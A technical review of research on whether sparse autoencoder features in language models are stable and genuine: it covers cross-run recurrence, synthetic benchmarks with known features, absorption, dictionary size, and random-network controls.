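Training 96 SAEs takes too much compute for routine use. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) asked whether one run is enough to predict which features would reappear in other runs. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 atoms on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, again with the data in a fixed order. They called a feature stable if both other runs had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7, and unstable if neither did. At $k = 64$, 64% of features were stable. Jedryszek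 and Crook found matches for fewer than 10% at the same layer, which again shows how much the training method matters.

Lim and colleagues computed six statistics for each feature and combined them with logistic regression to predict whether the feature was stable. They evaluated the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature is ranked above a randomly chosen unstable one, so random guessing gives 0.5. All six statistics together reached 0.869, while firing rate alone reached 0.610.

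| Statistic | AUROC alone | Loss when removed from the six |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding: mean cosine with the ten nearest atoms | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Rise in squared error when the feature is removed | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean coefficient when firing | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of the encoder row | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Firing rate | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder offset | 0.545 | 0.004 |

The classifier also works on models it was not fitted to. When fitted on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M and 0.819 on Pythia-410M, within 0.012 of classifiers fitted on those models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled each statistic to its spread in GPT-2, compared with 0.823 for a classifier fitted on GPT-2. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, because the rise in squared error, which varies 142 times as much in GPT-2, dominated the prediction. Transfer between stages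 of training was weaker. A classifier fitted after 50 million tokens scored 0.697 on the same model after a billion tokens.

These scores are somewhat inflated because Lim and colleagues left out features that matched in only one of the other two runs. For Pythia-160M, this removed about 16% of the features that fired often enough to test. Labels based on two comparisons are also noisy. A feature that returns half the time has a one in four chance of counting as stable and the same chance of counting as unstable. With four comparisons, the AUROC of crowding alone rose from 0.812 to 0.857, which may reflect cleaner labels, the exclusion of more intermediate features, or both.

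### Why crowded features return

Features with close neighbours reappeared across runs more often than isolated ones, which is the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They thought that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while directions in a crowded region could rotate.

They first checked whether crowding could produce matches by geometry alone. They randomly rotated the other run's dictionary, which keeps all the angles between its atoms but destroys any correspondence with the first run. No pair then reached a cosine of 0.7, so they labelled the best-matching features as stable, keeping the proportion of stable features the same as before. Crowding predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.501, no better than guessing.

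This control doesn't rule out a shared subspace, because rotating the whole dictionary also rotates the subspace. If both runs place many atoms in the same small subspace, a crowded feature could match a neighbour of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing coefficients. For stable features, the median correlation was 0.90 with the best match and at most 0.03 with the second-best. Agreement was higher in the most crowded tenth of features, at 0.95. So most matches seem to be the same feature, at least judging by when it fires.

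The original expectation rests on confusing atoms that are close together with features that fire together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that neither kind of similarity constrains the other, even when reconstruction is exact. Two features can have identical atoms and never fire on the same input, or have orthogonal atoms and always fire in proportion. The proof compares features from two SAEs, but both combinations are also possible within one dictionary.

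The curvature on inputs where a feature fires shows that rotational freedom comes from features firing together. Lim and colleagues found that a stable feature's coefficients were almost uncorrelated with those of its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary, with a median correlation of at most 0.03. For rare features with similar firing rates, this implies that the two share about 4% of their firings. On the other 96% of the feature's firings, the neighbour is inactive and cannot offset the error if the feature's atom turns towards it. An atom with close neighbours can therefore be well determined, provided that those neighbours fire on different inputs.

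This explains why crowding need not harm recurrence, but not why crowded features return more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts that every run learns, while isolated features arise by chance from the starting point. Unfinished training could produce the same pattern. Among 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, a direction's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours is only about 0.15. An atom that has barely moved from its random start would therefore be isolated, and it would have no counterpart in another run. Consistent with this, the six statistics predicted best early in training, with an AUROC of 0.937 at 50 million tokens, when only 15% of the labelled features were stable. Comparing each atom with its starting direction, as Wang and colleagues did for ordered SAEs, would test this explanation.

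The first token of each text is another possible influence. Lim and colleagues kept it, although its activation norm is 9 times the median in Pythia-70M and 34 times the median in GPT-2. Such tokens produce the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan studied, so some of the features with large effects may serve only to reconstruct that direction.

### Comparison with Fisher information

Three of Lim and colleagues' statistics are closely related to the fixed-code variance of an atom, which is inversely proportional to $n\,p_j\,\mathbb{E}[z_j^2 \mid j \text{ fires}]\,(1 - R_j^2)$. The first is the firing rate, $p_j$. The second is the mean coefficient, which is a rough guide to the mean square. The third is the rise in squared error when the feature is removed, which equals $z_j^2 + 2 z_j\, r^\top d_j$, where $r$ is the residual. If the residual has no component along the atom, the average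 rise is exactly the mean squared coefficient.

In the formula, halving the firing rate is as harmful as halving the mean squared coefficient. But in the experiment, the firing rate added nothing to the other five statistics, while the mean coefficient added more than any other. This fits the experiment's design, since all the runs used the same data and sampling error could not make them disagree. None of the six statistics measures $R_j^2$ or the curvature that remains after refitting the codes, although both are directly relevant to whether an atom can rotate. Adding them to the classifier would show whether flat directions explain some of its errors.

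Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only predict whether a feature recurs across training runs, which doesn't establish that the feature is a true one. It would correctly label the merged atom for "animal" and "dog" as stable, even though that atom combines two features.

The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". There is good evidence that it works as a null check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although a language model could still describe many of the features convincingly. Calling stability a faithfulness filter goes too far if it means the features that pass are the network's own.

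### What to name

A sensible rule is to name a feature if it recurs, and to name only the subspace if the subspace recurs without the feature.

For a single feature, we should report the number of runs along with the share of matches. If a feature matches in both of two new runs, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval for its reappearance probability is only 0.22. Ten matches out of ten raise this limit to 0.74. Both the atoms and their coefficients should agree across runs. A single-run classifier can help choose which features to test first, but it can't replace checking them in new runs.

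If the feature doesn't recur, we can group it with the features that fire alongside it and compare the group's span between runs. The overlap should be well above that of random subspaces of the same dimensions, and it helps to include a group known to recur for comparison. A recurring plane for the months is informative because it has only two dimensions, but we learn little about any one concept from a recurring region with 450 of 768 dimensions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) predicts that the starting point and the regularisation affect agreement on subspaces less than agreement on single directions, and proposes to test this by training with and without weight decay.

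A claim about a subspace should not depend on which atoms span it. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi removed the activation's component in the subspace of one block associated with months. The probability that the model assigned to month names fell from 86% to 41%, while removing a random block's subspace left it at 86%. Any other set of atoms with the same span would have given the same result. If neither the feature nor its subspace recurs across training runs, we should not present the description as a finding about the network.

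## Substitutes for the missing ground truth

Retraining with a different random seed exposes features that depend on the seed, but a mistake caused by the loss or the sparsity setting appears in every run. To detect such mistakes, researchers have trained SAEs on artificial activations whose features they chose, compared dictionaries of different sizes and from different datasets, and applied the same methods to untrained networks.

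### A benchmark with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Song and colleagues' matched synthetic test had only 16 features. SynthSAEBench builds each activation in four steps:

1. Choose which features fire, with some correlation between them. By design, the most common fires on 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%.
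2. Give each of these features a random positive coefficient.
3. Apply a hierarchy of 128 family trees, which cover 10,880 features. Switch off every child whose parent is off, and keep at most one child of each parent.
4. Multiply each remaining feature's atom by its coefficient and add up the results, plus a fixed offset.

About 34 features fire on an average input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 atoms on 200 million samples, at sparsity levels from 15 to 45 active features. They measured the average cosine between matched learned and true atoms, and computed an F1 score for how well each learned feature's firing predicts the firing of the nearest true feature.

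Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, although their reconstruction was poor. MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor feature scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the true features overlapped more, MP-SAEs explained more of the variance but their cosine and F1 fell. For most SAEs, the scores barely changed across five seeds, so the amount of error was repeatable, but the wrong atoms may have differed from seed to seed.

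Linear classifiers trained on the true labels reached an F1 of 0.974, so the activations contain enough information to detect almost every common feature, given labels for it. An SAE has no labels and must also discover which features exist, so this result doesn't show that the activations alone determine the dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, because the features really are linear directions. But some of the errors may come from the task itself. The true features include 10,752 children that never fire without their parent, so reconstruction doesn't determine their directions. This doesn't affect the F1 score, which depends only on when features fire. The SAEs also have only a quarter as many atoms as there are features, which rewards atoms that mix several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this second problem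 and keep it deliberately, since they expect SAEs for language models to be too small as well.

### How far synthetic results transfer

Synthetic data can refute a general claim, such as the claim that low reconstruction error implies correct features. Good results on synthetic data are harder to generalize to real models. The benchmark assumes linear features, simple correlations and simple hierarchies, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that nobody knows how to set the number of features or their overlap to match a real model.

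BeFOND, which detected rare features well on this benchmark, also did better on Gemma 2 2B than the SAEs that Vafaii and colleagues compared it with. It was better at detecting a concept with a single feature and at changing one attribute of an entity without changing others. These tests measure usefulness, so they do not show that BeFOND recovered Gemma's own features. Nelson and colleagues' multistep encoder reached close agreement between runs on synthetic data, but not on Pythia.

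Failing the benchmark also doesn't guarantee that an SAE will fail on a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test because an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. However, they estimate that the benchmark's features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. If the real model has far fewer features, they would overlap less, and an SAE that fails the benchmark could still work on that model.

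### A sparsity limit that repeats its mistake

*Sparse but Wrong* used a five-feature toy model to show that a low sparsity limit can make an SAE learn the wrong dictionary. A two-feature example shows that the wrong dictionary can also be unique. Let $a$ and $b$ be orthogonal atoms whose coefficients are 1 whenever they fire. Feature $a$ fires alone on 50% of inputs, $b$ fires alone on 30%, and both fire on the remaining 20%. We fit two atoms with non-negative codes.

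If only one feature may fire per input, the true dictionary has an average squared error of 0.20, because it loses one feature on every joint input. Turning the second atom from $b$ towards $a$ by an angle $\beta$ changes the error to

$$0.3\sin^2\beta + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\beta),$$

which reaches its minimum of 0.10 at $\beta \approx 27°$. Turning the first atom instead gives 0.13 at best, so the minimum is unique.

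| Limit on active features | Best dictionary | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on every input | $a$, and an atom 27° from $b$ | 0.10 |
| 1.2 on average | $a$ and $b$ | 0 |
| 2 on every input | Any two atoms in the plane with $a$ and $b$ on or between them | 0 |

With a limit of 1, which is too low, all runs that reach the minimum agree perfectly on a wrong atom. Raising the limit to 2 removes the reconstruction error, but the solution is then no longer unique. Choosing the sparsity level by agreement between runs, as Song and colleagues suggest, would therefore favor the limit of 1. The reconstruction error at that limit is only a weak sign of the problem, since it is 8% of the mean squared length of the activations.

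Knowing the true number of active features would not be enough to choose how many a small SAE should use. In SynthSAEBench, 34 true features fire on average, but most SAEs worked well with 25 active features because they have too few atoms to represent every true feature. With more active features, the SAEs detected a larger share of true firings but also produced more false ones.

### Parents absorbed by their children

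Absorption occurs when a parent feature fails to fire on inputs where one of its children fires. The merged dictionary for "animal" and "dog" is an extreme case. Peng and colleagues observed a partial version in TopK SAEs trained on the outputs of Gemini Embedding 2, Google's text-embedding model, with single words as inputs. The table shows how often the feature for words beginning with "a" fires on words beginning with each of four longer prefixes, for three SAEs.

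| Atoms in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 atoms, the SAE has separate atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which also contains part of the direction for "a". The feature for "a" therefore stays off on most words beginning with these pairs, so the label "words beginning with a" would be wrong for most words beginning with "ab".

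Peng and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of atoms available to a family of features, such as "pet" with the children "dog" and "cat". With one atom, the best choice is mostly "pet" with a little of each child. With two atoms, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no atom fires on all pets. With three, the SAE can represent the parent and each child separately, but only if it is allowed to use two atoms per input.

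The original SAEs used $k = 32$ at the small sizes and $k = 128$ at the two largest. When Peng and colleagues used $k = 128$ throughout, the drop at intermediate sizes disappeared, so it was probably caused by the tight sparsity limit, which a new seed would not change.

### Stitching dictionaries together

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether SAEs converge on a canonical set of features as they grow. It defines a canonical set as unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature splits into simpler ones). It compares eight SAEs on GPT-2, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304, and two on Gemma 2 2B.

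Their first method, SAE stitching, inserts a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Let $r$ be the smaller SAE's residual on an input, and let the inserted feature have atom $d$ and coefficient $z$. If we ignore the offsets, the squared error changes by

$$\|r - zd\|_2^2 - \|r\|_2^2 = z^2 - 2z\,r^\top d.$$

If the smaller SAE missed the feature completely, then $r^\top d = z$ and inserting the feature lowers the error by $z^2$. If it already represented the feature, then $r^\top d = 0$ and the error rises by $z^2$, because the stitched SAE now counts the feature twice. On a single input, insertion helps when more than half of the feature's contribution is missing.

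Testing every combination would have taken too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger SAE's features by their highest cosine similarity with any atom of the smaller SAE. If a feature fell below a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma, they called it novel and added it to the smaller SAE. Above the threshold, they swapped it in for the similar features there. They moved step by step from 768 atoms to 12,288, and on average both additions and swaps improved reconstruction, which means the smaller SAEs had missed some information entirely.

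Some features in the larger SAE each resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those features. The second method, the meta-SAE, tests this by training one SAE on the atoms of another. It decomposed an atom for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of the parts resembled features of smaller SAEs.

A sparse decomposition is only limited evidence that a network uses the component directions separately. Suppose a network has its own features for "physicist" and "chemist", with a cosine similarity of 0.5. A meta-SAE could rebuild both from a shared "scientist" atom plus one specific atom each, even if the network never uses the "scientist" direction separately. The decomposition shows that the two features share a direction, but finding out whether the network uses that direction separately would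 require an experiment on the network.

### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. Their uniqueness theorem concerns dictionaries that reconstruct exactly, whereas their second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small to do so. Suppose the network has $M$ features of its own, and an SAE with $m < M$ atoms comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. Order the features by firing rate, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of the firing rates of all features after the first $m$. There is then a constant $C$, which doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$, such that the SAE approximately recovers every feature with

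$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

The reason is that an SAE with low total error can't afford to represent a common feature badly. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The SAE's $k$ equals the true number of active features.
- Both dictionaries satisfy the lower restricted isometry property.
- For any two features, each fires without the other on a minimum share of its inputs.
- When features fire together, their coefficients vary over the whole range of possible combinations.

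A larger SAE leaves a smaller remainder $T(m)$, so it should keep a smaller SAE's common features and add rarer ones. SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets.

The guarantee covers few features. If firing rates fall as $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and even with $C = 1$ the theorem covers only the 64 most common features of an SAE with 4,096 atoms. In SynthSAEBench, the 12,288 features beyond the first 4,096 have firing rates that add up to at least 6, while no feature has a rate above 0.4. The condition would therefore cover no features, though the SAEs clearly learn many. Peng and colleagues also found that SAEs recovered far more features in simulations than the theorem guarantees.

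A third theorem allows families of one parent and two children. It guarantees features that fire on nearly the right inputs, but it does not guarantee that they recover the children's directions. It also depends on the hard limit of $k$. Under an $\ell_1$ penalty, Dorrell's result rules out child features in an optimal solution, so making such an SAE larger does not necessarily recover absorbed parents.

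### Features that persist across sizes

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on about 90 million embeddings from Gemini Embedding 2 and a similar number from Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They called a feature persistent if it had a one-to-one match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. Chance matches at this threshold are negligible in thousands of dimensions. With 4,096 atoms, 72.6% of features persisted for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. When they compared coefficients instead of atoms, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%.

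For Gemini, they also repeated the training with a new seed and with a higher $k$:

| Atoms | Original $k$ | Matched after a new seed | Persistent | Persistent with $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

The often-quoted 70% is the highest figure among the three sizes. At 32,768 atoms, a new seed alone leaves 45% of features without a match, and requiring matches at both larger sizes raises that share to only about 52%. Most of the unmatched features at that size could therefore be due to the new seed rather than the change in size.

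The last column doesn't fully fit the absorption explanation. If a tight limit on active features creates merged features, raising $k$ should make a small SAE's features more persistent, but for Gemini it made them less persistent at all three sizes. This may be because 128 active features are too many for a small dictionary.

A cosine threshold of 0.7 also can't distinguish a merged atom from a pure one. The atom $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ has a cosine of 0.707 with $b$, so the merged dictionary for "animal" and "dog" would match the true one completely. In the prefix example, the merged atom for "ab" in the SAE with 2,048 atoms has a weight of 0.85 on the pure "ab" atom, which would easily count as a match. A feature that persists at this threshold keeps roughly the same direction, but its meaning may still change.

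### Features shared between datasets

To compare features across data, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms and $k = 64$ on five mixtures of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of features had a match in an SAE trained on another mixture. The share for principal components was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. Features that occurred often in both mixtures were much more likely to match. The recovery principle predicts this, but slow learning of rare features would produce the same pattern.

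The comparison with principal components shows that similar covariances alone don't explain the overlap. But this baseline is lenient because principal components with nearly equal variances can rotate freely after a small change in the data. One of the five mixtures also contains the data of the other four. A more informative control would train two SAEs with different seeds on separate random samples from the same mixture. At the neighbouring sizes of 4,096 and 32,768, changing only the seed left 13% and 45% of features unmatched, so the seed may account for a large part of the disagreement between datasets.

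### Whether the two sets of findings conflict

The two studies differ in almost every part of the setup:

| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Inside GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B | Outputs of two embedding models |
| Sparsity in larger SAEs | Swapped-in features usually reduce the number active | $k$ rises from 32 to 128 |
| Matching | Groups of similar atoms, cosine above 0.7 or 0.4 | One-to-one, cosine of at least 0.7 |
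| Features classified | Those of the larger SAE | Those of the smaller SAE |

They agree that small dictionaries are incomplete, since the recovery principle also predicts that larger SAEs add new features. The last row resolves much of the remaining conflict, because the 2,974 persistent Gemini features at size 4,096 correspond to only 2.3% of the atoms in the largest SAE. All of them could persist even if most of the other atoms in that SAE were combinations.

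Leask and colleagues disagree with Peng and colleagues about which features are the simple ones. Leask and colleagues decompose features of large SAEs into parts that resemble features of small SAEs. Peng and colleagues treat the atoms of their largest SAE as simple, and decompose a smaller SAE's feature about "transform" into atoms for the word itself, the Transformers films, electrical transformers and related concepts. Neither decomposition tests whether the parts it treats as simple are in fact simple.

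Leask and colleagues use an example of three colours and three shapes to explain why large SAEs might learn combinations. Six atoms, one for each colour and one for each shape, can represent every coloured shape with two atoms active at a time. With nine atoms, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one has to be active. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine once the dictionary is large enough.

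A single "blue square" atom can reconstruct every blue square exactly only if colour and shape always have the same relative strength. The recovery principle assumes that these strengths vary independently, so it rules out this example. Whether real coefficients vary enough has to be tested empirically, and the answer may differ between concepts.

The sparsity limit probably matters too. Peng and colleagues predict that combinations will disappear in an SAE with enough atoms and a large enough $k$. In their SAEs, the median cosine between atoms for different prefixes fell from 0.144 at size 32,768 to 0.008 at size 131,072, which fits the prediction, although $k$ also doubled. Size alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Leask and colleagues' largest SAE had 98,304 atoms for activations with only 768 dimensions.

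The studies are therefore compatible if a core of common features is stable while many other features depend on size, sparsity and seed. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that current SAEs find a single canonical dictionary. To test the remaining disagreement directly, researchers could apply meta-SAEs to Peng and colleagues' largest dictionaries and measure persistence on GPT-2 while varying $k$ separately from size.

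### Networks that have learned nothing

A good description of a feature may not be evidence that the feature is real. In the usual automated test, a language model reads examples on which the feature fires and writes a description. It then uses the description to judge which marked tokens activate the feature in other examples. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights.

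For the largest model, the descriptions of SAE features scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones. The gap was wider for small models. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared. SAE features can therefore be describable even if the network has learned nothing, as long as each token always has the same input vector.

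The features themselves did differ when Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in random networks most features continued to respond to one or a few tokens. A description such as "fires on the word *table*" can be accurate in both kinds of network, so its accuracy is little evidence of what training added. It also doesn't show that the feature would return in another run. In Gerasimov and colleagues' random GPT-2, many features were readable but few were stable.

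Agreement between different trained networks is harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues found that about 11,000 of the 131,072 features in their largest Gemini SAE had a counterpart in the Nemotron SAE, with a correlation of at least 0.7 between the two features' coefficients. The shared features include "trade tariffs and protectionism" and "trigonometric half-angle identities", which seem too abstract to come from single tokens. But both networks processed the same texts, so some matches may reflect the texts alone. Comparing each feature with those of a randomised copy of the network would help identify such matches.

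Controls can also test the benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SynthSAEBench to compare 35 trained SAEs with deliberately damaged ones, including two with random weights and one whose atoms are shuffled between features. It also includes a perfect SAE that contains the 4,096 most common true atoms and returns their exact coefficients. A useful benchmark should rank the perfect SAE first and the damaged ones last. But shuffling the atoms leaves every code unchanged, so a score based only on when features fire cannot detect it. Such a score needs to be paired with one that uses the atoms, such as a measure of reconstruction or of the effect of steering the model.
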